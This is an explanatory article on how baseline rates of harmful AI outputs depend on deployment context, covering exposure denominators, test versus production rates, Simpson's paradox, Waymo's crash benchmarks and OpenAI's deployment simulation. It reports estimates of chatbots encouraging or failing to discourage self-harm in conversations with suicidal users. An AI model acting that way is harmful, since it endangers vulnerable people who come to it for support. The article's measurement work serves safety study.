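# Baseline rates of harmful AI outputs and how they depend on deployment context

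## What a baseline rate is and why it changes with context

A baseline rate of harmful AI outputs is how often an AI system, under stated ordinary conditions, produces responses or actions that meet a stated definition of harmful. Developers, regulators and researchers use it to judge whether the rate for a new model or a new group of users is high or low. Baseline rates differ between kinds of system, such as chatbots, coding assistants, self-driving cars and hospital software. They also differ within a single product, depending on who uses it and for what. The product, task, users, safeguards and setting together make up the deployment context.

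Baseline rates matter mostly for interpreting incident reports. Public databases now list thousands of cases in which AI systems reportedly did harm, and people cite the growing count as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that the count alone is not enough to show this. If reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, journalists may be paying more attention, or people may be using the systems twice as much.

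Knowing the amount of use solves only part of the problem, because a product's rate of harm can rise even as the model improves if its users shift from programmers to lonely teenagers. This raises the question of whether anyone can interpret incidents, or even rates, before separating them by context. The arithmetic needed to answer it is simple, and it is the same for a car as for a chatbot.

### Outputs, incidents and injuries

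A harmful output is a response or action that meets the stated definition, whether or not it hurts anyone. An incident is a reported event in which an AI system is said to have caused or nearly caused harm. An injury is harm that a person actually suffers. These often occur separately. A chatbot may encourage self-harm in a conversation that the user closes and forgets, which is a harmful output with no incident or injury. A man may also die after months of talking to a chatbot whose replies never met the definition, and if his family sues, the case becomes an incident without a harmful output.

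The three differ enormously in size. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, estimated that in 2025 conversational AI systems encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million conversations with users in the United States. They found 12 entries for the same kind of event that year in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports. Six concerned individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three described safety tests in which testers got bad responses from a chatbot, and three were general stories about the problem. The 4 million is a rough estimate with a weakness discussed below, but no plausible correction would bring it near 12. Anyone who quotes a "number of harms" therefore has to say which of the three they counted.

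Context changes how severe a harmful event is as well as how often it happens, but a rate counts every event equally. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot spilling water, which does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of a person who needs assistance.

### Events divided by exposure

A rate is the number of harmful events divided by exposure, which is the number of opportunities for the harm to occur. For cars, exposure is usually measured in miles driven. For chatbots, it can be measured in several ways, and the choice affects the rate.

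A hypothetical chatbot has 100,000 users. In one week, they hold 400,000 conversations with it and receive 4 million replies. Of those replies, 400 are harmful, spread across 200 conversations with 100 different users.

| Unit of exposure | Calculation | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | 400 ÷ 4,000,000 | 10 |
| Conversation | 200 ÷ 400,000 | 50 |
| User in that week | 100 ÷ 100,000 | 100 |

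All three rates are correct, and they describe the same week. Measuring over a longer period can also change the rate per user. If a different 100 people receive a harmful reply each week, the rate over four weeks is 400 per 100,000 users. If the same 100 people receive one every week, the rate stays at 100, but the problem is different because the harmful replies are concentrated among a few users.

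Changing the unit can change which of two products looks safer. Suppose one chatbot produces 10 harmful replies per 100,000 in conversations of 100 replies, and a rival produces 40 per 100,000 in conversations of five. The rival's rate is four times as high per reply, but if harmful replies seldom cluster, it is only a fifth as high per conversation, at about 200 per 100,000 conversations against 1,000. Santoro finds the same ambiguity in hospitals, where the denominator could be every model output, every AI-assisted decision by a clinician, or every patient encounter in which an AI system is running. He adds that each choice implies a different view of who is responsible.

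A rate needs a full specification before anyone compares it with another. Mengesha and colleagues propose a template: among a given set of subjects that have a given opportunity for harm, how many events of a given kind occur in a given period? In their self-harm example, the subjects are conversations between US users and chatbots, the opportunity is the user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the event is the system encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them, and the period is a calendar year. Counting all conversations in the denominator, instead of only those about suicide and self-harm, would give a far lower rate from the same events.

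The numerator, the count of harmful outputs, can also be wrong. Companies seldom have people read the conversations, and instead use a grader, a model or classifier that labels outputs as harmful or not. When harmful outputs are very rare, a grader that wrongly flags even a small share of harmless outputs can produce more false alarms than true cases, which inflates the measured rate unless the analyst corrects for them.

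### Elicited rates and production rates

Most published figures on harmful outputs come from tests. Testers collect prompts likely to make a model misbehave, run the model on them and report the share of bad answers, which is called an elicited rate. A production rate is the share of harmful outputs in a representative sample of real use. The two rates can differ by a factor of a thousand, and a drop in one doesn't guarantee a drop in the other.

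Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give both for a series of models that OpenAI has deployed in ChatGPT. Their production rates come from de-identified conversations. Their elicited rates come from OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real user prompts that had earlier led models to misbehave. Some of the figures for the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 are these:

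| Category of harmful output | Production rate per 100,000 replies | Share unsafe on challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 → 19.7 | 1.8% → 4.1% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 → 23.6 | 11.4% → 16.3% |
| Self-harm | 5.6 → 5.5 | 5.1% → 7.2% |
| Violence | 7.7 → 11.3 | 9.1% → 14.5% |
| Hate | 11.4 → 38.0 | 11.7% → 15.9% |

For violent wrongdoing, the elicited rate more than doubled while the production rate fell by almost half. Someone who had seen only the test results would have wrongly expected more such outputs among ChatGPT's users. Both measurements can be correct, because a model can get worse on the hardest prompts while getting better on the mild ones, which make up the overwhelming majority of real traffic.

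There is no fixed factor for converting an elicited rate into a production rate. GPT-5's elicited rate is about 50 times its production rate for violent wrongdoing and nearly 1,200 times for violence. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 rely mainly or wholly on the share of tests passed or failed. They warn against reading such shares as probabilities of harm in use. When they combined failure rates with estimates of how common each kind of prompt is in real use, systems with similar benchmark scores had implied risks that differed by an order of magnitude.

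The figure of 4 million conversations is probably too high, perhaps by a great deal, because it multiplies an elicited rate by ordinary exposure. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the share of chatbot replies to suicidal users that were bad from the best public figures, which were OpenAI's. They derived a share of about 60% for 2024 and the first half of 2025, falling to 8% by the end of 2025, but OpenAI had measured its models on "challenging" self-harm conversations. They argue that a comparison between years is more reliable than either total, because a stable bias cancels out. That holds if the gap between elicited and production rates stayed constant, and the violent wrongdoing figures are a reason not to assume it did.

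Elicited rates are still useful for studying rare failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations will hardly ever appear in a sample of real traffic, so if it is catastrophic, evaluators have to look for it deliberately. The resulting rate does not measure how often the failure happens in ordinary use.

Production rates also depend on context, because they average over whatever people happened to be using the model for. Williams and colleagues drew their sample from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and excluded business customers, coding agents, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Their rates for two successive models also come from different months, when people may have asked for different things.

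### The overall rate as a weighted average

That average has an exact form. Let w_c be the share of all use that takes place in context c, so that the shares add up to 1, and let r_c be the rate of harm within that context. The overall rate R is

R = Σ w_c × r_c

The sum runs over all contexts. R can change because the rates change, the shares change, or both. A change in R caused only by a change in the shares is a mix shift.

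In an invented example, a company replaces an old model with a new one, and each gives a million replies. People use both models for coding and for companion chat, where they talk to the AI as a friend or partner.

| | Old model: turns | Old model: harmful per 100,000 | New model: turns | New model: harmful per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 900,000 | 10 | 500,000 | 8 |
| Companion chat | 100,000 | 200 | 500,000 | 160 |
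| All use | 1,000,000 | 29 | 1,000,000 | 84 |

The old model's overall rate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 29, and the new model's is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 160 = 84. The new model's rate of harmful outputs is 20% lower in both coding and companion chat, but its overall rate is nearly three times as high because companion chat makes up half of its use instead of a tenth.

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, though Karl Pearson and George Yule had described the effect about half a century earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) uses the term strictly, for a difference that has the same direction in every subgroup but reverses or disappears when the subgroups are combined. This can happen because the two overall rates are averages that weight the subgroups differently.

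The same reversal occurs in real data. von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf (2020), in *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates*, compared early data from China and Italy on the share of confirmed Covid-19 cases that ended in death. The share was lower in Italy in every age group but higher overall, because most confirmed cases in Italy were people aged 60 and over, while most in China were people aged 30 to 59.

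The usual remedy is to standardise, which means applying the same mix of contexts to both models. On the old model's mix, the new model's rate is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 160 = 23.2, against 29 for the old one, and the 20% improvement reappears. Von Kügelgen and colleagues asked the equivalent question about Covid, which was whether Italy's rates would have led to more or fewer deaths with China's distribution of cases by age.

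Their formulas also measure how much the mix contributes. For the two models, the total change is 84 − 29 = +55. Changing only the rates and keeping the old mix gives −5.8, while changing only the mix and keeping the old rates gives +76. These add up to 70.2, and the remaining −15.2 arises because the rates and the mix changed together. The mix calculation counts the additional companion chat at the old rate of 200, but the actual rate was 160.

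Standardising requires choosing a mix of contexts, and the choice is harmless here only because both contexts improved by the same proportion. Suppose coding had improved from 10 to 8 while companion chat had worsened from 200 to 210. On the old mix, the rate falls from 29 to 28.2. On the new mix, it rises from 105 to 109. Both comparisons are properly standardised, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the new model is safer. When contexts move in opposite directions, a single standardised number hides the fact that one of them got worse, so it is better to stratify, that is, to publish the rate for each context separately.

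An average can hide changes within individual contexts even when the mix of contexts stays the same. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a language model to be less biased on one attribute makes it more biased on others. The pooled results showed no such effect. When the results were split by context, bias worsened significantly on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status in prompts that described an ambiguous situation. The paper presents this as Simpson's paradox. Under the strict definition it is probably a weaker, related effect, because the reported worsening is confined to the ambiguous contexts, but someone who reads only the pooled figure would still miss it.

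### Confounding by context and by users

In the example, context distorts the comparison between models because companion chat makes up more of the new model's use and has a higher rate of harm whichever model handles it. This makes context a confounder, a third factor that affects both what is being compared and the rate of harm. The paradox could not arise if the two models had the same share of companion chat, or if companion chat were no riskier than coding.

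Randomly generated data seldom meet these conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman that put the probability of a full reversal below 3%. In AI deployments, however, the conditions for confounding are common, because companies launch different models into different products and people move on to new uses within months.

Differences between user populations also confound comparisons of baseline rates, even when the product and task are the same. If two groups use a chatbot for emotional support, one mostly adults who have had a bad week and the other mostly teenagers in crisis, the second will have far more conversations in which a harmful reply is possible. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own estimate, which applies ChatGPT's figures to all chatbots and treats conversations as equivalent regardless of the user's age.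 Most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers, and platforms where users talk to invented characters are popular with that age group, though much smaller than ChatGPT. A rate for chatbots in general may therefore be a poor guide to the risk for a fifteen-year-old on one of those platforms. When the harm is an injury rather than an output, the analyst also has to compare the cases with a background rate, because some users would have come to harm without any AI.

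In medicine, Santoro wants the denominators of error rates split by race, gender, insurance status and clinical pathway. He wants this for fairness as much as accuracy, because an overall rate can look good while one group of patients bears most of the errors.

Time can also confound comparisons between models. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour rates in ChatGPT week by week and found that, for the median category, the rate varied more during the life of one model than between one model and the next. The reverse was true for the categories with the largest swings. The researchers caution that OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions and other settings in those months, so changes in how people used ChatGPT are only one possible cause. Whatever the cause, a before-and-after comparison that uses a single week on each side of a launch could easily find a difference unrelated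 to the new model.

### What a mix shift cannot do

A weighted average always lies between its lowest and highest components. With rates of 10 for coding and 200 for companion chat, the old model's overall rate must be between 10 and 200, whatever the mix of the two. This range gives a quick test of the claim that a rate jumped because "the users changed", since a shift between these uses cannot by itself push the old model's rate above 200.

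A change in the mix of uses could explain a rate of 84, since the old model would also reach 84 if companion chat grew to about 39% of its use. It could not explain a rate of 230, because no mix of contexts with rates from 10 to 200 averages 230. The rate within at least one context must have risen, or people must have found a use that was not on the list. When comparing two models, no difference in mix can reverse their order if every context rate of one lies below every context rate of the other. The reversal in the example could happen because the two models' ranges, 8 to 160 and 10 to 200, overlap widely.

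A shift between the listed contexts can't by itself explain a total outside the limits, but a shift within one of them could. "Companion chat", for example, covers several kinds of conversation, and may include a small group with people in crisis where the rate is 2,000 per 100,000. If that group grows, the rate for companion chat rises above 200, and the overall rate could in principle do the same, even though the model behaves exactly as before in every kind of conversation. Measured rates also have sampling error, so a total slightly outside the limits could be due to chance.

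### Where stratifying goes wrong

One obstacle to splitting the data finely is that harmful outputs are rare, so small groups contain very few of them.

The invented example already has this problem. The old model's coding rate of 10 per 100,000 is based on 90 harmful outputs, and the new model's rate of 8 is based on only 40. If the events are independent, the standard error of a count is roughly its square root, so the difference of 2 between the rates has a standard error of about 1.7 and could easily be due to chance. The companion chat rate also fell by 20%, from 200 to 160, but those rates are based on 200 and 800 harmful outputs. That difference of 40 has a standard error of about 15, so the improvement is fairly secure. If the company split its coding turns further, by country or by age of user, hardly any of the resulting differences could be distinguished from chance.

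In the data of Williams and colleagues, the rate of extremist content in production was 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies over four successive models. The first change is a rise of about 18-fold by their measure, the largest in any category they compare with the challenging prompts. Very little can be inferred from it, because at 0.1 per 100,000 a sample of a million replies would contain only one case. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a floor of about one message in 200,000, or 0.5 per 100,000, below which the forecasting method in the same study cannot be expected to measure behaviour.

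The membership of each group can also change. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example from the SAT, an American college admission test. Between 1992 and 2002, the average verbal score rose from 501 to 516, yet it fell among students at every grade level. Schools had become more generous with grades, so the best B students now counted as A− students, which lowered the average of both groups. The overall average correctly showed an improvement, while the averages by grade wrongly suggested that students had got worse. The same could happen with chatbots if a company changed the classifier that sorts conversations into topics. Moving the mildest companion chats into "general conversation" could raise the rate of harm in both categories without any change in the model's behavior.

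A harder problem is that the mix, treated so far as an obstacle to fair comparison, may itself be a result of the thing under study. The encyclopedia's entry describes a case from Hesslow, in which birth control pills raise the risk of blood clots through a chemical in the blood and lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself causes clots. A researcher who compares only women with the same pregnancy status removes one of the pill's real effects from the comparison. Pregnancy is a mediator here, a step on the way from cause to effect, and adjusting for a mediator answers a narrower question than adjusting for a confounder. Researchers cannot tell from the data alone whether they are dealing with a mediator or a confounder, so they have to know how the situation came about.

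How to judge the new model in the example depends on why companion chat grew from 10% to 50% of use. If companion chat became more popular across the industry, the standardised rate of 23.2 is the fair figure. If the company caused the shift by giving the model a flirtatious voice and advertising it to lonely people, the standardised rate hides the effect of that decision. The new model is safer on the same mix of uses, but the number of harmful outputs rose from 290 to 840 on the same amount of use. A company that publishes only the standardised rate leaves out that increase, which is what matters to the people who receive those outputs.

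This is why any adjusted rate should be reported with a total. But the total can also be misleading, because the new users may have come from a service with a higher rate of harmful outputs. If the additional 400,000 turns of companion chat would otherwise have taken place on a rival service with a rate of 300 per 100,000, they would have produced 1,200 harmful outputs there instead of 640 here, so the move resulted in a net reduction of 560. Mengesha and colleagues ask for such net figures, though the data needed to calculate them rarely exist.

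Their self-harm estimates show that the rate of bad responses can fall while the total rises, even without any adjustment for mix. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The share with a bad response fell from 60% to about a third, but the number of bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. They label this trajectory "mitigating". When they allowed for uncertainty in their inputs, the label held in 59% of simulated runs, and most of the rest were too close to classify.

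## Self-driving cars: crash rates matched to place and time

To standardise a rate, an analyst needs to know how much use falls in each context, and for most AI systems nobody outside the company has that information. Self-driving cars are the best-measured exception. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, records where and when its cars drive and publishes the mileage. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's Safety Impact Hub, a web page that compares its crash rates with those of human drivers. Police forces and highway agencies have counted human drivers' crashes and miles for decades, so human crash rates are available for comparison.

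### Building the human benchmark

The human benchmark is an estimate of how often people would have crashed if they had driven the robotaxis' miles. To build it, Waymo's researchers start with state databases of police-reported crashes and official estimates of vehicle miles.

A robotaxi fleet's crash rate counts vehicles, so it should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles among human drivers, not the rate of crashes. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo gives the national figures for 2022 as 5.9 million police-reported crashes, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Comparing a fleet's rate with the crash rate makes the fleet look nearly 1.8 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

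The researchers then discard driving that the robotaxis don't do. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) kept only passenger vehicles on surface streets (roads other than freeways) in the three counties where Waymo then had enough miles: San Francisco, Los Angeles and Maricopa, which contains Phoenix. The researchers have to apply the same filters to the crashes and the miles, or the rate is meaningless.

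Matching by county is still crude, because passengers often take robotaxis to busy commercial districts. Chen and colleagues divided each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres, worked out the human crash rate in each cell, and averaged those rates, weighting each cell by the miles Waymo drove there. This raised the human rate of police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles in San Francisco, and from 4.31 to 4.91 in Maricopa. For crashes with serious injuries in Los Angeles, the adjustment made no detectable difference.

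The weights change as the service grows. In San Francisco, Waymo drove most of its first 100,000 driverless miles in the Sunset, a neighbourhood where people crash less than in the rest of the city, so the adjustment at first lowered the human benchmark. After the service spread to the dense northeast, the adjustment raised the benchmark by more than a third. Without the adjustment, cars that drove as well as before would have appeared to get worse as they moved downtown.

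The same method works for hours of the day, but Chen and colleagues could apply it only in San Francisco, where a county agency had estimated traffic by time of day for 2016.

| Time of day | Share of human miles | Share of Waymo miles | Human rate of police-reported crashes (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 am to 6 am | 2.8% | 5.6% | 1.31 |
| 6 am to 9 am | 14.9% | 9.0% | 0.66 |
| 9 am to 3:30 pm | 37.9% | 15.7% | 0.96 |
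| 3:30 pm to 6:30 pm | 20.4% | 29.2% | 0.99 |
| 6:30 pm to 3 am | 24.1% | 40.5% | 1.25 |

The last column averages 1.00 when weighted by human miles and about 1.08 when weighted by Waymo's miles, close to the 1.07 that the researchers report. The correction is small, perhaps because the widest evening band groups 7 pm with 2 am. The researchers warn that coarse bands can hide a real difference.

### Results by place, day and hour

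Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues adjusted for place and time together in *Do time of day and day of week matter*. They used traffic data from Inrix to split human driving in 2023 by county, day and hour, and compared it with 127 million driverless Waymo miles through September 2025. Between midnight and 4 am, human crash rates were 2.00 to 4.82 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.67 to 6.23 times on weekends. Only 1.5% of human miles are driven in those hours, so they barely affect the overall average. Waymo's fleet drives four times as large a share of its miles overnight as human drivers do, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal*.

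A human population with the robotaxis' mix of places and times would have 1.41 to 1.71 times the crash involvement of the overall population. Against that adjusted benchmark, Scanlon and colleagues found these differences:

| Crash outcome | Waymo's rate against the benchmark | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
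| Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

The adjustment is large, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If the multiplier for injury crashes is anywhere in that range, removing it changes the 82% reduction to between 69% and 75%. Waymo's rates of injury and airbag crashes were also lower than human drivers' in every time band, so its overall rates would be lower whenever both drove the same mix of hours. Waymo estimates that its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same miles, 189 of them between 8 pm and 4 am.

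Human crash rates vary even more between cities. In a companion study of the 50 most populous US urban areas, Waymo's researchers found that drivers in Memphis were in fatal crashes on surface streets 8.4 times as often per mile as drivers in Boston. The national average is about three times Boston's rate and a third of Memphis's, so a robotaxi that exactly matched it would be much more dangerous than local drivers in Boston and much safer than those in Memphis. Across all 50 areas, the fatal crash rate on surface streets was 2.3 times the rate on freeways.

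The Safety Impact Hub covers more than twice the mileage of the study by hour, but Waymo adjusts its benchmark there only for place. Through June 2026, these were the rates of crashes in which anyone reported an injury:

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
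| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All areas | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's highest rate, in Los Angeles, is less than half the lowest human rate, in Phoenix, so no mix of these five areas could reverse the result. Crashes with an airbag deployment were also 82% lower, and crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 95% lower. The last figure is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark.

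The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169. Those 88 are about half of all Waymo's injury crashes. A city where most crashes were rear-end collisions would see a smaller reduction than the overall 82%.

### The Insurance Institute's analysis

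The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, also found lower crash rates, using a simpler benchmark. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses crash reports submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which an automated system was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. Waymo's own studies use the same reports.

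Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any physical contact, including a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to tell the police about a crash only if someone is hurt or the damage passes a threshold, and many don't report even then. The threshold is $1,000 in California and Texas and was $300 in Arizona.

Teoh and colleagues made the two sets of crashes comparable by hand. They reduced 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that happened off public roads, involved a car under manual control or weren't really crashes. This left 736 cases. For each one, they read the company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known brand. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 cases (22%), of which 64 involved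 Waymo cars with no human driver.

Over 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers on surface streets in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The result depends on this sorting. Without it, Waymo had 372 driverless crashes in the usable cases, or 7.4 per million miles, and a direct comparison with police data would have made robotaxis appear over 80% more dangerous than human drivers. Judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but the judgements are consistent with police involvement, which the federal records noted in 68% of the crashes that the researchers judged reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

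In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to apply a similar rule and classed 27% of comparable incidents as possibly reportable, instead of 22%. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its rate would be about 1.59, still 61% below the human rate.

Teoh and colleagues matched human drivers by urban area, year and road type, but not by neighbourhood or hour. Their total also weights cities differently for human drivers and robotaxis, but this matters little. Applying each city's human rate to Waymo's mileage there changes the benchmark from 4.06 to 3.84 and the reduction from 68% to 67%.

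City boundaries matter far more. In San Francisco, the reduction was only 35%, from a human rate of 2.40 to Waymo's 1.56. The human rate covers the whole urbanised area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars stayed roughly within San Francisco itself. For San Francisco County alone, Chen and colleagues reported a human rate of 5.86 before reweighting and 8.08 after. Waymo's 1.56 would be about 81% below the higher figure, though this is only a rough check because the two analyses differ in years and methods. Even the ranking of cities depends on the boundary. On Waymo's hub, the human benchmark for injury crashes is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while in the IIHS data the two cities are almost equal.

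IIHS limits its conclusion to Waymo's cars in the places studied. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and said the present data system couldn't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly above the human rate, but Waymo's figure was based on only two crashes.

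The size of the benefit also depends on which crashes are counted. Waymo describes its robotaxis as "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver", according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). The hub's figures support that claim for serious injuries, but for injuries of any kind they imply a rate five to six times lower. The IIHS figure for police-reportable crashes implies a rate about three times lower.

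### Unreported crashes, empty cars and company data

NHTSA estimates that about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to police. To account for these, Waymo multiplies its human benchmark for injury crashes by about 1.47. Without this correction, the hub's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit each city. It makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, where the reductions are at least as large, so the correction cannot account for the whole advantage. Chen and colleagues note that some Californian police agencies record few or no crashes without injuries, which makes the human rate there too low and biases some comparisons against Waymo.

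Empty cars have the opposite effect, because there are fewer people to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS comparison, 31 had nobody inside. Using all the driverless operators in the federal data, Jang found that 28% of sufficiently serious crashes injured someone when the vehicle was driverless, compared with 66% when it was human-driven. The share was 44% for driverless vehicles with someone aboard, so occupancy accounts for about 42% of the gap in severity between 28% and 66%. It doesn't explain why driverless cars crash less often. Waymo adds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and the rate of crashes with airbag deployment fell by about as much as the rate of crashes with injuries.

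Waymo employees wrote the benchmark studies and chose the outcomes, boundaries and weights. This conflict of interest matters less because they publish crash identifiers and mileage by location, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. The IIHS researchers are independent of Waymo, but their mileage data and crash descriptions come from the company. Company reports can be incomplete. Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, entered a consent order with NHTSA after failing to fully report a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, calls for independent oversight and data access for outside researchers.

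None of this evidence settles whether robotaxis cause fewer deaths. The United States had 1.20 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024. At that rate, there would be about 3.3 deaths over Waymo's total mileage. At half that rate, the expected number would be between one and two, and there could easily be none or three by chance. For this reason, Waymo groups fatal crashes with serious-injury crashes instead of reporting them separately.

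### Which human driver to compare with

The average human crash rate includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues argue that a crash rate below this average doesn't make a robotaxi "safe", because the average reflects how people actually drive, not how well they could drive. Waymo uses the average to estimate its effect on current road safety. A benchmark for sober, attentive drivers would require their mileage as well as their crashes, and nobody measures those miles.

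Human-driven cars may also crash more partly because they are older on average. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo tested this with insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars. Compared with only recent human-driven models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so car age explains very little of the difference.

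Matching by hour makes it harder to decide which human drivers to compare with a robotaxi. People crash more at 2 am partly because the streets are dark and other drivers are drunk, which affects robotaxis too, and partly because they are drunk or tired themselves, which doesn't apply to robotaxis. The adjusted benchmark includes both causes. It is a fair measure of what the robotaxi prevented if the passenger would otherwise have driven home drunk, but it probably overstates the benefit if the passenger would have taken a taxi with a sober driver. Waymo knows of no public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers that cover the same range of crashes, so the size of this effect is unknown.

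### Highway miles and missing mileage

Driving conditions are easier to mismatch when comparing crash rates for driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human supervises. Drivers use many of these systems mainly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. A company that compares crashes per mile with the system on against the average for all roads wrongly attributes the highways' lower crash rate to the system.

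Suppose a system has no effect on safety. Drivers use it on freeways for 95% of its miles, while freeways account for 30% of driving in general. If the fatal crash rate is 1 on freeways and 2.3 on surface streets, as in Waymo's study of 50 urban areas, the system's rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 2.3 = 1.07. The rate for all driving is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2.3 = 1.91. The system appears to prevent 44% of fatal crashes because a larger share of its miles are on freeways.

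For years, Tesla compared the crash rate of Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, over mostly highway miles with a national average for all roads. Comparing highway miles with highway miles would fix this mismatch. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) provides separate human benchmarks for freeways and surface streets so that robotaxi studies can compare crash rates on the same type of road.

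Tesla's newer robotaxi service has driven too few unsupervised miles to show whether its cars are safer than human drivers. They had covered only 380,000 by July 2026, according to Electrek. At the human rate in the IIHS study, people would average about 1.5 police-reported crashes over that distance, so a count of zero or three could easily be due to chance.

Most other operators' mileage is missing because the Standing General Order doesn't require them to report it. In December 2025, Scanlon and colleagues knew of no company except Waymo that had released both detailed mileage and crash data for a driverless fleet. Without mileage, researchers can still compare the kinds of crash that robotaxis and human drivers have. Jang found that the share of crashes involving only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on how he defined a reportable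 crash. Researchers can't tell from this which group crashes more often, because the share of single-vehicle crashes can fall when other crashes become more common.

Researchers can work around the missing mileage by using the number of times a car is struck from behind as a proxy for how much it drives. With this method, Jang estimated that driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead about an eighth as often as human drivers did. The method fails if the cars' behaviour, such as abrupt braking, changes how often other drivers hit them. Scanlon and colleagues consider it poorly suited to self-driving cars because automation controls the whole drive and could affect every type of crash.

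The federal records can also mislead about severity. Jang counted 791 crashes in which a tow truck took away only the self-driving car, and 159 in which one took the other party's vehicle. Operators tow cars that can't resume driving by themselves, even after slight damage. When he treated any crash with a tow as serious, reversing crashes made up 10.3 times as large a share for driverless cars as for human drivers. No reversing crashes remained in the driverless group when he counted only tows of the other vehicle.

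## ChatGPT: forecasting rates of misbehaviour before a model is released

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because both have a record on the road. A company about to release a new chatbot has no record of real use for it, but does have logs of conversations with the previous model. OpenAI developed a method called deployment simulation, which replays those conversations with the new model to forecast how often it will misbehave. Williams and colleagues then checked the forecasts against real conversations after release.

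### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The researchers start with a uniform random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations. For each message, they delete everything that came after it in the conversation. The new model writes the next reply, and another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades it using a fixed prompt for each category of misbehaviour. The forecast is the share of replies that the grader labels as misbehaviour. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

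The forecast is a standardised rate, because it applies the old mix of uses to the new model:

forecast = Σ w_c(old) × r_c(new)

Here w_c(old) is the share of conversations in context c before the release, and r_c(new) is the new model's rate in that context. Waymo's researchers had to reconstruct such weights from traffic data for each cell and hour. OpenAI doesn't have to define the contexts, because a random sample of conversations contains them in the right proportions. The forecast will match the production rate if people keep using ChatGPT for the same things and the simulated model behaves like the deployed one.

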